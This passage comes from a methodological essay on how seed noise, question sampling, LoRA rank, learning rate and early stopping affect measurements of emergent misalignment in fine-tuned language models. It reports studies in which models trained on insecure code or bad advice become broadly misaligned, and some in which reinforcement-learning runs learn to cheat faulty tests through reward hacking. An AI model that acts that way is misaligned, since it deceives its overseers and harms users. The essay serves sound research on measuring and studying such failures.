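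The Ministral-3-14B control shifted by 0.275 after training on secure code, while no other control shifted by more than 0.090. EMERGE suggests that training on code in general may be partly responsible, since this was the only control without matching prompts. An unlucky run could also explain the large shift. Each control was trained only once, so the results can't separate these explanations. A few more seeds of this control would help to do so.

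The paper is inconsistent about whether each control shared a seed with its harmful counterpart. It also overstates the effect of a shared seed, claiming in one place that it prevents training randomness from causing a difference between the two. A shared seed can give both runs the same starting weights and prompt order, but their training answers differ, so their updates differ from the first step. The runs can then diverge in ways that another seed would not repeat.

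### Why more responses soon stop helping

Suppose an arm has R runs and the researchers collect m responses from each. Let σ_b be the between-run standard deviation, and let σ_r² be the variance of a single response within a run, counting a misaligned response as 1 and any other as 0. If the questions are fixed, the variance of the arm's mean misalignment rate is

σ_b²/R + σ_r²/(Rm).

More responses reduce only the second term. More runs reduce both.

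As an illustration, take a recipe with a mean misalignment rate of 20 percent and a between-run standard deviation of 8 percentage points. (These numbers are made up to show the arithmetic.) One response from a randomly chosen run has a total variance of 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16. Differences between runs account for 0.08² = 0.0064 of this, which leaves σ_r² = 0.1536. With one run and 400 responses, the standard deviation of the measured rate is

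√(0.0064 + 0.1536/400) ≈ 0.082,

or 8.2 points. Ten times as many responses reduce it only to 8.0.

| Responses from one run | Standard deviation from responses alone | Total standard deviation | Equivalent number of independent responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6.2 points | 10.1 points | 16 |
| 100 | 3.9 points | 8.9 points | 20 |
| 400 | 2.0 points | 8.2 points | 24 |
| 4,000 | 0.6 points | 8.0 points | 25 |

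The last column comes from the design effect, which survey statisticians use when they sample people in groups, such as households. It is the actual variance divided by the variance that the same number of independent responses would give. Independent responses would each come from a different run, and 400 of them would give a variance of 0.16/400 = 0.0004. The actual variance is 0.006784, so the design effect is about 17, and the 400 responses carry as much information about the recipe as 400/17, or about 24, independent ones.

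The general formula is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between runs. In this example ρ is 0.0064/0.16 = 0.04. The equivalent number of independent responses cannot exceed 1/ρ = 25, however many responses the researchers collect from the run.

A researcher who treated the 400 responses as independent would report a 95 percent margin of about plus or minus 4 points. That is roughly right for the model tested, but the margin for the training recipe should be about 16 points. Taking 80 responses from each of five runs, for the same total of 400, would cut the standard deviation of the recipe's estimate from 8.2 points to 4.1.

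Collecting more responses helps more when the runs differ less. If the between-run standard deviation is 2 points, close to the value in some of the refusal experiments, the design effect for 400 responses is only about 2. The measured rate then has a standard deviation of 2.8 points, and half of its variance comes from the responses. Collecting 4,000 responses would reduce the standard deviation to 2.1 points.

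### Adding the choice of questions

The formula above is enough for a claim about one fixed list of questions. Researchers usually want to say something broader, and then the list is itself a sample. If the recipe's misalignment rate varies between questions with a standard deviation of σ_q, a random list of K questions adds approximately

σ_q²/K

to the variance of the arm's mean. This term does not contain R, because every run answers the same questions. For example, if σ_q is 15 points, a list of eight questions adds a standard deviation of 5.3 points and a list of 48 adds 2.2. In the earlier example, ten runs with 400 responses each would bring the standard deviation from runs and responses down to 2.6 points, so with eight questions the choice of questions would be the larger source of uncertainty.

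Published scores show a similar imbalance. For a Qwen model trained on insecure code, Zhang and colleagues list the average harmlessness score, from 0 to 100, on each of 24 questions. The averages range from 74 to almost 100, with a standard deviation of 7.8. If the questions were a random sample, the overall mean would have a standard error of about 1.6 points, while random variation in responses contributes about 0.5 at most. Even 1.6 is probably too low, because the list consists of eight questions in three formats each.

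When two arms answer the same questions, much of this uncertainty cancels, unless the runs differ in which questions they answer badly. One run may do unusually well on a question about money and another on a question about boredom. If the list of questions is short, these differences can look like a difference in overall alignment.

### When a better run is only noise

For example, Zhang and colleagues searched for a less misaligned model by training Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with 29 learning-rate schedules, which set how the size of the training steps changes over time. They then looked at pairs of runs in which the better-aligned model fit the training data at least as well as the other, and recorded the largest gap in alignment score.

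On the 24 original questions, the largest gap was 16 points on a 100-point scale, which looks like a real effect. The comparison was then repeated with varying numbers of questions from two larger sets.

| Number of questions | Largest gap, general user questions | Largest gap, questions about harm |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 9.9 | 14.4 |
| 50 | 7.0 | 9.1 |
| 100 | 5.2 | 4.1 |
| 200 | 4.1 | not tested |
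| 320 | not tested | 1.5 |

The gap shrank roughly as a power law as the number of questions grew, and the fitted curves explained 80 to 90 percent of the variation. At least some of the runs that looked better therefore did so because of noise.

Collecting too few responses can't explain the large gaps between runs. Zhang and colleagues collected 100 responses to each of the 24 original questions, or 2,400 per run. A score between 0 and 100 has a standard deviation of at most 50, so the standard error of a run's mean was at most about 1 point. Among 29 equally aligned runs, the highest and lowest means would typically differ by 4 points or less. Most of a 16-point gap must have come from runs that did well or badly on particular questions, or from real differences between the schedules. Asking new questions separated these two causes, which asking the same 24 questions another thousand times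 would not have done.

Researchers who train image classifiers ran into the same problem earlier. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained 60,000 networks with different seeds on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Some fully trained networks were more than a percentage point more accurate than others, but keeping the best seeds gave almost no benefit on other images, because those seeds had been lucky with the particular images used to pick them. When Jordan split the test images into two halves, the quarter of networks that did best on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second.

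Jordan also derived a way to estimate how much the networks really differed. The method takes the variance between runs on the test set and subtracts the variance that would appear if each network made its errors independently from one image to the next. The measured standard deviation was 0.149 points and independent errors alone would give 0.145, which leaves

√(0.149² − 0.145²) ≈ 0.034.

The paper's more exact estimate is 0.033 points, less than a quarter of the spread that the test scores seemed to show.

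A similar subtraction works for misalignment rates. If a run answers K questions n times each, and p_q is its measured rate on question q, the variance due to its responses is approximately

(1/K²) × Σ p_q(1 − p_q)/(n − 1).

Averaging this over the runs and subtracting the average from the variance of their measured rates estimates σ_b² for that list of questions. If the estimate is near zero or negative, the evaluation shows no clear difference between the runs.

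Jordan's split is a useful second check because the subtraction doesn't remove a run's quirks on particular questions. Researchers can divide the questions into two halves, keeping different formats of the same question together, and check whether the runs that score worst on one half also score worst on the other. The covariance between the two sets of scores estimates how much the runs differ in general. With only five runs, this estimate will be very rough.

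Real differences between seeds are much more plausible in emergent misalignment experiments than in ordinary image classification. Jordan found two cases where seeds made a larger real difference, and both resemble these experiments. The first was unstable fine-tuning. Across 1,000 fine-tuned copies of BERT-Large, an early language model, the estimated real standard deviation in accuracy was 2.08 points, compared with 2.24 points measured. For the smaller BERT-Base, it was 0.21 points, compared with 0.80 measured. The second was testing on data unlike the training data. Networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, had a real standard deviation of 0.034 points on similar images but 0.257 points on a test set of sketches. Emergent misalignment experiments also test a model on data unlike its training data, since they fine-tune it on one subject and then test it on others.

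## Choosing which datasets, settings and models to vary

Training Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice with twenty seeds gives a fairly precise estimate of that recipe's misalignment rate. Another dataset, learning rate or base model could still give a very different rate, and running more seeds of the same recipe would not show this. Researchers with a fixed number of runs have to divide them between more seeds per recipe and more recipes, and the best division depends on the claim they want to make.

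### Three ways to spend 24 runs

Suppose a researcher wants to study datasets of one kind, such as bad advice on different subjects. Let σ_d be the standard deviation of the true misalignment rate from one dataset to another, and σ_b the between-run standard deviation as before. If the researcher picks D datasets at random, trains R seeds on each and evaluates every run thoroughly, the overall average estimates the typical rate for this kind of data with variance

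σ_d²/D + σ_b²/(DR).

When the total number of runs, DR, is fixed, only the number of datasets changes the result. The table shows 24 runs with made-up values of 10 points for σ_d and 8 points for σ_b.

| Design | Standard error for one dataset's rate | Standard error for the average over such datasets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 dataset, 24 seeds | 1.6 points | 10.1 points |
| 6 datasets, 4 seeds each | 4.0 points | 4.4 points |
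| 12 datasets, 2 seeds each | 5.7 points | 3.3 points |
| 24 datasets, 1 seed each | 8.0 points | 2.6 points |

Training many seeds on one dataset is the right choice for testing a claim about that recipe or measuring the standard deviation between runs. But the result isn't enough to support a claim about bad advice in general.

Training once on each of 24 datasets gives the most precise average but little information about any single dataset. The measured rates would have a standard deviation of √(10² + 8²), or about 12.8 points, and the researcher could not separate the variation due to datasets from the variation due to seeds. Training with two seeds on each of 12 datasets makes the average only slightly less precise, and it gives 12 pairs of runs that differ only in their seed. That is enough to estimate a shared between-run standard deviation to within about 20 percent.

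*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* is the clearest example of testing many recipes with one seed each, with 104 runs across eight models and 13 datasets. Each model's overall score is an average of 13 runs, which reduces the noise from individual runs. Qwen3-8B scored 0.236 and Gemma-3-12B scored 0.220, and the paper treats the two as different because their confidence intervals, which leave out seed noise, don't overlap. If seed noise gives a single run's score a standard deviation of even 0.05, the difference between two 13-run averages has a standard error of 0.020, which is larger than the 0.016 gap between these models. The gap between the top two models, which scored 0.565 and 0.306, is about 13 times that standard error, so seed noise of this size could not explain it.

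All 104 runs used seed 0. For a given model, every run probably started from the same random LoRA matrices, and if those happened to make misalignment more likely, averaging over datasets would not remove the effect. Giving each run its own seed would have required no extra compute.

### Crossed grids

A crossed grid includes training runs for every combination of the factors, such as each of two datasets with each of two models. Every run counts toward both the dataset comparison and the model comparison. With six seeds per combination (24 runs) and a between-run standard deviation of 8 points, the average difference between datasets and the average difference between models each have a standard error of 3.3 points.

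The grid also shows whether the dataset matters more in one model than in the other, which separate experiments on different models and datasets cannot show. But this estimate is a difference between two differences, so its standard error is larger, at 6.5 points, and matching the precision of the simple comparisons would take four times as many runs. Small grids often miss such interactions, so a researcher may report an average effect that holds in neither model.

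In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) crossed three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing and summarizing). They fine-tuned a separate model on harmful answers from each of the 12 combinations and tested each model on all 12. Misalignment spread more strongly to prompts with the same task than to prompts with the same subject. For example, a model trained on harmful medical tutoring would tend to misbehave more when tutoring about finance than when summarizing medical texts.

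The experiments used one fixed seed, but their main comparison is less exposed to seed noise than most. It compares one trained model's behavior on different prompts, so the effect of a seed that makes the model more misaligned on every prompt largely cancels out. The experiments also found supporting results in three model families. Comparing how strongly two training datasets cause misalignment overall is riskier, because the misalignment rates come from different training runs.

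When training has several stages, each stage has its own randomness. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned three models in two stages, with five seeds for the first stage and matching seeds for the second. Five paired runs show how much the final result varies, but not how much of the variation comes from each stage. Running the second stage with two seeds from each first-stage model would separate the two sources without extra first-stage runs.

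### Bad advice and insecure code

The choice of dataset can matter far more than the seed. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and, separately, on reckless medical advice. Insecure code caused significant misalignment in 28 percent of model-seed pairs according to their main text, or 7 of 23 (30 percent) according to their appendix. Medical advice caused it in all 12 models. They list only one medical result per model, so the fairest comparison is between those 12 models and the five of 12 that insecure code affected under at least one seed.

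Part of this difference comes from the test. Schreiber and Goldstein's sentence completions are about harm and human safety, which is close to what reckless medical advice teaches. They also used TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common false beliefs. Medical advice made seven of the 12 models significantly worse on TruthfulQA, and Schreiber and Goldstein describe the rate after insecure code as comparable, at about half. In GPT-4o, insecure code lowered accuracy on a deception benchmark by 23 points but hardly changed how often the model refused harmful requests (98.1 percent, versus 99.0 percent after secure code). A study that varies the dataset but uses only one test can't show whether a dataset causes more misalignment or just misalignment that the test is better at detecting.

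Even datasets meant to differ in one respect usually differ in others. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on the risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and the second round of risky advice no longer misaligned it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After the researchers made the lengths similar, the second round of risky advice could misalign the model again.

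The corrected result casts doubt on whether the original is evidence that realignment makes a model resistant to later harm. Rao and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is more brittle than earlier work suggested. But they don't state how many seeds they used or report any repeated runs. They saw similar trends with medical advice, which helps, but showing that length was the cause would take several runs with the original answers and several with the shortened ones.

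Zhang and colleagues built two datasets from the same chemistry questions on a public forum, one with the most upvoted answers and one with the most downvoted. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the upvoted answers, which might seem harmless, also caused some.

### When training stops, and how fast it goes

Schreiber and Goldstein also tested checkpoints from the middle of training. For each run that ended up misaligned, they found the latest checkpoint at which the insecure-code model was not significantly worse than its secure-code counterpart. By then the models had learned 93 percent of the coding task on average, and in five of the seven runs they had learned at least 90 percent. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the most misaligned final checkpoint of any open model, but at step 8 of 40 neither of its runs was significantly worse than its secure-code counterpart.

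Models trained on medical advice learned much less before becoming unsafe. One model had no safe checkpoint, and the other 11 had their last one by step 4, when the training loss had completed an average of only 39 percent of its eventual drop. The number of training steps can therefore change which datasets and models look dangerous.

A checkpoint that shows no significant drop in alignment isn't necessarily safe. If insecure code truly lowered alignment by two standard errors at three checkpoints in a row, at least one of the three tests would miss it about 86 percent of the time (assuming independent noise), and the search would label that checkpoint safe. Schreiber and Goldstein also tried system prompts meant to bring out misbehavior. Under three of these prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43 to 48 percent of the time, close to the fully trained model's 52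 to 53 percent and well above the secure-code model's 21 to 27 percent.

The learning rate also matters. OpenAI's service doesn't provide intermediate checkpoints, so Schreiber and Goldstein retrained GPT-4o with 0.03 times the default learning rate. The alignment gap between insecure and secure code fell from 2.38 to 0.56 points on the ten-point scale, while the model kept 97.7 percent of its performance on the coding task. They tried only one reduced rate, so the result doesn't show which rate is best.

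Zhang and colleagues point out that many claims about which data cause the most misalignment don't account for settings such as the learning rate. In most of their experiments, misalignment rose as the training loss fell, so one dataset may look worse than another only because the model learned it more thoroughly in the same number of steps. Comparing the datasets at several checkpoints, or at more than one learning rate, would show whether their ranking depends on how thoroughly the model has learned each one.

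### Model size

Across GPT-4o and their 12 open models, Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.67 between a model's size and the effect of insecure code (p = .012). Only models above 200 billion parameters showed significant harm under both seeds. For medical advice, the correlation was 0.90. They caution that the insecure-code result could be driven by DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o, which they call the two largest models. These two had the largest effects, but GPT-4o is not one of the two largest models. They estimate that it has about 200 billion parameters, and three of the other models have more.

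Recalculating the correlation from the published effects gives 0.79 for all 13 models, somewhat higher than the reported figure. It is 0.68 without DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o, so these two don't explain it on their own. Without all four models of 200 billion parameters or more, it falls to 0.32, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero with only nine models. The evidence that model size matters therefore comes mostly from the difference between the four largest models and the rest. Two of those four are versions of the same DeepSeek model, and their effects were 3.74 and 1.82 points, so something other than size made a large difference.

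Larger models also received different training. Schreiber and Goldstein set the learning rate for each model with rules of thumb, so size and learning rate may have changed together. The medical experiment used many of the same models, so it repeats the result on new data but doesn't rule out learning rate as a cause. To produce emergent misalignment, Africa and Mani trained their 7- to 20-billion-parameter models for two epochs and their 70-billion-parameter models for seven.

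*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* used one learning rate for all its models and found no clear relationship with model size between 4 and 70 billion parameters. The rank correlation in its results is about −0.12. This doesn't contradict Schreiber and Goldstein, whose correlation depends on much larger models. The paper also shows how the effect of a setting can be mistaken for a property of the model. Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed after fine-tuning on any of the 13 datasets, possibly because LoRA trained the attention weights in only 16 of its 64 layers. The other 48 use a different mechanism, which LoRA didn't train.

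Askin and colleagues cite work by Edward Turner and others, who found emergent misalignment consistently across model sizes, including some models of about a billion parameters, after training on bad medical, financial and risk-taking advice. These results are compatible with a threshold at 200 billion parameters because that threshold applies to insecure code. Training on Schreiber and Goldstein's own medical advice significantly misaligned every model they tried, down to 4 billion parameters.

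Small models may not recognize that the code is insecure. A commenter on *Open problems in emergent misalignment* suggested this after finding that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave misaligned answers only a third as often as the 32-billion-parameter version. Harmful advice is easier to recognize, and its effects are easier to detect with questions about everyday life. Small models can therefore show emergent misalignment even if larger ones show more of it. To test this directly, researchers could train small and large models on both datasets, with several seeds for each combination, and ask every model the same questions.

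### A sweep over LoRA rank

*Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (Cundy, 2025) describes a larger sweep of one setting, LoRA rank. Researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, suspected that LoRA itself contributes to emergent misalignment. LoRA limits how much a model can change, which may make it easier for the model to adopt a generally malicious character than to learn the specific skill of writing insecure code. If so, misalignment should be low at very small ranks, where the model learns little, and at very large ones, where it has room to learn the skill.

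In one study, researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on insecure code at 18 ranks from 2 to 512, with three seeds per rank (54 runs in total). As they had predicted, average misalignment rose with rank until about rank 50 and then fell. But the overall rate was only around 2 percent, and most of it came from two questions, one about the model's wish and one about making money quickly. Other questions followed different patterns.

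At such a low rate, a few answers can create a peak. If each run produced 400 answers, 2 percent would be eight misaligned ones. Suppose the true rate were 2 percent at every rank and the between-run standard deviation were 1 point. The average of three seeds would then have a standard error of about 0.7 points, and the highest of 18 such averages would typically be about 3.3 percent. Cundy's overall trend is better evidence than the single highest rank, because neighboring ranks would have to rise and fall together by chance to produce it. But if two questions produced most of the misalignment, the trend may reflect those questions more than LoRA.

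Lower numerical precision could also explain the decline at high ranks. To save memory, the researchers stored the model with 4-bit precision at ranks above 192, which were five of the 18 ranks tested. Repeating a few lower ranks with 4-bit precision would show whether the precision mattered. Models trained at higher ranks may also have answered more often in code, which the judge tends to rate as incoherent, so the coherence threshold could have removed more of their answers. Cundy calls the results noisy and notes that some significant misalignment remained at high ranks, which the theory does not predict.

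Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found a similar rise and fall in subliminal learning. They trained models on number sequences written by another model that had been told to love a certain animal. The preference transferred most strongly at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Transfer peaked at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles. The eagle peak is uncertain, because another table in the paper shows the preference in 35 percent of answers at rank 64 and 72 percent at rank 128.

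Nief and colleagues usually repeated each experiment with six data-generation seeds, because those seeds affected the results much more than the training seed did. Using six training seeds on one dataset would have made the effect look far steadier than it was. When a model generates the training data, as in most bad-advice datasets, it is worth generating at least two versions from the same instructions.

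### The base model is a single run too

Chang and colleagues studied 150 small models and attributed about 49 percent of the variance in average refusal behavior to the pretraining data recipe, 32 percent to the pretraining run and 19 percent to the post-training seed, all with wide uncertainty. Pretraining, the long first stage that produces a base model, involves its own random choices. Fine-tuning runs on one base model all start from the same pretraining run, so adding more fine-tuning seeds would not show how the results would differ after another run on the same pretraining data.

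Few researchers can afford to repeat pretraining. Base models from different developers are a partial substitute, although they also differ in data and design. Two versions of one model, such as DeepSeek-V3.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, share most of their training history and should count as less than two independent examples.

### What a run costs

*Open problems in emergent misalignment* put the price of one GPT-4o run on insecure code at about $32 in early 2025. At that price, the 24 runs in the earlier table would have cost $768, excluding evaluation. In 2026, Askin and colleagues needed 20 to 75 minutes on one high-end GPU for each LoRA run on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, so 24 runs would take 8 to 30 hours.

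Other kinds of fine-tuning study show that a small budget can pay for repeated runs with different seeds. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), a study of models that classify prompts as safe or unsafe, used ten seeds in some of its conditions. Its rented computing, including pilots and follow-ups, took 109 hours and cost $88.60 in total. In a much larger study, Nief and colleagues ran about 10,000 experiments of just under an hour each.

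Evaluation costs money too, and researchers can trade responses for runs. If a run costs c and one judged response costs e, the number of responses per run that gives the most precise average for a fixed budget is

m = √((c/e) × (σ_r²/σ_b²)).

In the earlier example with a 20 percent misalignment rate, σ_r²/σ_b² is 24. If training a run costs as much as judging 1,000 responses, the best number of responses to judge is about 155 per run.

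### Confirming the best setting with fresh seeds

After a sweep, researchers tend to pick the setting with the best result, but that result is usually due partly to luck. Suppose ten settings all have a true misalignment rate of 20 percent, and a researcher trains three seeds of each. With a between-run standard deviation of 8 points and 400 responses per run, each setting's average has a standard error of 4.8 points. The lowest of the ten averages would typically be about 13 percent and the highest about 27 percent. Choosing the right setting would appear to halve misalignment, even though no setting had any effect.

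Real differences between settings reduce this problem but don't remove it. If the true rates had a standard deviation of 5 points, a setting that scored 10 points below the average would be expected to have a true rate only about 5 points below it. Correcting for multiple tests makes a false discovery less likely, but it does not correct the exaggerated estimate for the winning setting.

The remedy is to retrain both the chosen setting and the default, each with the same number of new seeds that weren't used to make the choice. The improvement should be estimated from these new runs alone, because the chosen setting was picked partly for its luck in the old ones. Testing on new questions helps for the same reason.

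Schreiber and Goldstein's checkpoints show what can happen without this precaution. For Qwen3-235B with seed 100, the latest safe checkpoint was at step 24, when the model had learned 97 percent of the coding task. From this run, a developer might reasonably have adopted a rule of stopping at step 24. With seed 200, the latest safe checkpoint was at step 12, when the model had learned 75 percent of the task, and by step 24 it was already significantly misaligned.

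## Checking whether runs fall into two groups

At step 24, one of Schreiber and Goldstein's Qwen3-235B runs was significantly misaligned and the other was not. With only two runs, this could be ordinary variation around one average. But a recipe can also produce two kinds of run, one with the behavior and one without, and then the average describes neither.

Suppose ten runs of a recipe have misalignment rates of 5, 8, 10, 13, 74, 77, 79, 81, 83 and 86 percent. Four runs are near 9 percent and six are near 80. The mean is 51.6 percent and the standard deviation is 36.9 points. No run falls between 30 and 70 percent, but a reader who saw only the mean and standard deviation and assumed a normal distribution would expect about four of the ten to fall in that range.

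Two very different improvements can also lower the mean by the same amount. If a new recipe halved the misalignment rate in the affected runs, from 80 to 40 percent, the mean would fall to about 28 percent. It would fall just as far if the affected runs stayed at 80 percent but made up only 26 percent of all runs instead of 60 percent. In the second case, most developers would get a fairly well-behaved model, but about a quarter would get a model as bad as before.

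The median can hide a small group of failed runs completely, because it comes from a successful run as long as fewer than half fail. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned image models to judge whether two objects were the same, then tested them on unfamiliar kinds of object. They report medians over five seeds, but add in a footnote that one of the five runs of their best model did much worse than the rest, as did two of the five runs of another model.

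### How a smooth trend can look like a jump

When runs fall into two groups, comparing model sizes with one run each is especially misleading. Suppose the share of affected runs is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent at five increasing sizes, while at every size the affected runs score near 80 percent and the others near 9. The true average score then rises smoothly from 16 to 73 percent. But with one run per size, there is a 57 percent chance of seeing a single jump from about 9 to about 80 percent, at a size that depends largely on luck.

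Zhao, Qin and colleagues argue in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2026) that this explains why some skills seem to appear suddenly as models grow. They trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 seeds for each model size. At many sizes the runs formed a high group and a low group. The most common accuracy jumped at a certain size, but the mean rose more smoothly. The share of runs above 20 percent accuracy and the average accuracy of those runs also rose more smoothly for the most part. However, the high group appeared suddenly, when models reached three layers or two attention heads per layer.

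They found similar groups in a language model. They replaced the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B with random weights, then trained 80 copies on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When the questions made up 10 percent of the data, some copies never learned the answer format and scored near zero, while the rest scored at least 25 percent, the rate expected from guessing. Replacing whole layers disturbs a model much more than changing the seed of a LoRA run does, so this experiment may exaggerate how often fine-tuning runs split.

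Another of their experiments is closer to emergent misalignment. They trained models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler wrong one, so only new sentences could show which rule a model had learned. Among the six-layer models, most seeds scored 100 percent on these sentences and some scored zero. Training on bad medical advice is similarly ambiguous, since a model could learn to give bad advice only about medicine or to be malicious in general. But Zhang and colleagues looked for runs that had learned only the narrow behavior and found no strong examples, which is some evidence that runs trained with their recipe don't split cleanly into two groups.

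### Groups that are less certain

Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, found what may be two groups of runs with a much larger model. They trained a 35-billion-parameter agent, which operates websites, to correct particular mistakes. In one mistake, on a job site, the agent wrongly believed it had already turned on a filter for remote jobs. Early attempts to fix this failed in all 14 tests, and they concluded in a draft of the paper that training could not fix it. Five runs with different seeds then produced the right click in 81, 24, 86, 0 and 76 percent of test cases.

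In a set of ten runs, about 40 percent were near 0.09 and 60 percent near 0.80. Sahu and Pandey checked these groups with Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far the results are from the closest distribution with a single peak. They call the result, p = .07, a rejection of a single peak, but it is above the usual .05 threshold. With five runs, p was .38. A model with two bell curves fit the ten runs much better than a model with one, but a single broad group that isn't bell-shaped could account for some of that advantage.

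To find the source of the variation, they paired each of three data draws with each of eight training seeds. Each draw was a fresh batch of the agent's own attempts. On the filter task, the data draw accounted for 48 percent of the variance and the seed for about 10 percent. Another 34 percent was residual variation, which neither the draw nor the seed explains on its own. The data draw and the residual also made up most of the variance on two easier tasks analyzed the same way.

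Repeated runs can differ a lot even when the seed's share is small. That share measures only whether a seed tends to do well or badly on every dataset, and there is no reason to expect a seed that puts one dataset in a helpful order to do the same for another. Effects like this end up in the residual, along with hardware noise. When Sahu and Pandey retrained an identical configuration, its score went from 0.05 to 0.86.

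Reusing data can hide a group of failures. None of the 24 runs trained on different subsamples of one batch scored below 0.10, compared with three of the ten runs trained on independent batches. If the true failure rate were the same for both sets, all three failures would fall among the ten independent-batch runs only about 2 percent of the time. Researchers who generate the bad advice for a misalignment study once and then vary only the seed could miss a group in the same way.

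Sumit, Haque and Sadeque (2026), in *Below the Noise Floor*, report that runs fell into groups in distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Their small model had to choose the right software function for a healthcare request. They used three to six seeds for each main method and called a run collapsed if its accuracy was below 55 percent. Three of the seven methods they compared with ordinary training had at least one collapsed run. The table shows those three methods and one other, with two alternative cutoffs.

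| Method | Accuracy of each run (%) | Runs below 50% | Runs below 55% | Runs below 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard distillation | 31.5, 48.7, 62.2, 81.1, 82.0 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Training for consistency between paraphrases | 52.3, 77.5, 80.2, 82.9, 85.6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Distillation only where the teacher is right | 0.9, 83.8, 86.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Distillation weighted by the teacher's confidence | 64.9, 67.6, 74.8, 88.3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

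The paper describes the runs of all three collapsing methods as falling into two groups, but it doesn't formally test this. The standard distillation runs look more like one wide group. The collapsed paraphrase run would have passed the 55 percent cutoff with four more correct answers out of 111. The run at 0.9 percent is much better evidence of a separate kind of failure. Sumit and colleagues read its output and found that the model stopped before naming any function in 107 of the 111 tests.

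They also conclude that two of their methods avoid collapse, based on four seeds each. If a method collapsed in one run out of five on average, all four runs would still avoid collapse 41 percent of the time.

### Groups that depend on when training stops

Runs can also look like two groups because they change at different times. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole in its training tasks to earn reward without doing the work. They defined its onset as the first step at which at least half of the model's sampled answers were hacks. For each of eight recipes, they trained ten runs with different seeds, then repeatedly split these at random into two sets of five. The two sets' median onsets differed by 24 percent on average.

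If a behavior spreads quickly once it starts, stopping every run at the same step can catch some runs before it spreads and others after. The runs would form two groups at that checkpoint, but the groups might disappear with more training. Misalignment can rise quickly, as it did after step 8 in one of Schreiber and Goldstein's DeepSeek-V3.1 runs. Measuring each run at several checkpoints would show whether the low runs stay low or rise later.

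### Evidence from misalignment runs

Most of this evidence is about skills. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested whether the misalignment rates of repeated runs fall into two groups.

Jose and Stastny (2026) come closest to this check in *Shallow Beliefs*. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on coding problems with faulty tests that let it cheat. Some runs learned to cheat and became broadly misaligned, while runs that never learned to cheat showed no increase in broad misalignment. Jose and Stastny grouped the runs by whether they cheated, so they didn't have to choose a misalignment cutoff after seeing the results. They then plotted each group's average misalignment, but they didn't test whether the misalignment scores themselves had two peaks.

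Their results also show why the share of affected runs and the severity within them need separate numbers. They first trained some models on documents that described reward hacking as acceptable, hoping to prevent the broader misalignment. Nearly all of these runs learned to cheat, so the share went up, and the cheating runs were also more severely misaligned. They scored 0.37 to 0.55 on a combined misalignment score from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating runs without the documents.

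Other misalignment studies don't settle whether runs fall into two groups. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a similar experiment by the UK's AI Security Institute as having low misalignment and high variance across seeds, which could come from two groups of runs or from one widely spread group. Averages over three seeds, such as those in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, would hide any groups. Africa and Mani excluded the runs that failed to become misaligned, which are the ones that would form a group with low misalignment. The five-seed results from Fraser and colleagues show no sign of an unaffected group, but they come from training on harmless data.

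### A procedure for checking

Researchers should decide what counts as an affected run before they look at the results. Matched control runs can help set the cutoff. If the controls all have misalignment rates below 5 percent, for example, a cutoff of 10 percent might be reasonable. Researchers can also choose a cutoff from pilot runs, but should then apply it only to new runs. The cutoff affects the reported share of affected runs even when the two groups are far apart. Sahu and Pandey put four of their ten runs in the low group but give the chance of failure as about 30 percent, which matches the three runs below 0.10.

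The next step is to plot every run as a separate dot, with an error bar for its evaluation noise, and to compare a one-group fit with a two-group fit. A common measure is the Bayesian information criterion,

BIC = k ln(R) − 2 ln(L),

where R is the number of runs, k is the number of values the fit has to estimate, and L is the likelihood of the data under the best fit. A lower BIC is better. For the ten invented runs at the start of this section, a single bell curve has two values to estimate and a BIC of 104. Two bell curves with the same width have four (two means, the width and the share of runs in one group) and a BIC of 76. A difference of 28 is strong evidence for two groups. Sahu and Pandey's difference was 13.

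Giving each curve its own width is risky with so few runs, because one curve can shrink around a single run and make the fit look arbitrarily good. Misalignment rates also can't go below zero, so if most runs are near zero and a few are higher, two bell curves may fit better than one even if all the runs belong to one lopsided group. To check for this, researchers can simulate many sets of ten runs from a lopsided one-group distribution, repeat the comparison on each set, and count how often two curves fit better than one by at least as much as they did in the real data.

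A scoring threshold can create groups too, because a small change in the scores of many answers can change a run's misalignment rate a lot. Repeating the plot with average alignment scores would show whether the groups depend on the threshold. Zhao and colleagues did a similar check, replacing accuracy with a continuous measure of error, and still found the groups.

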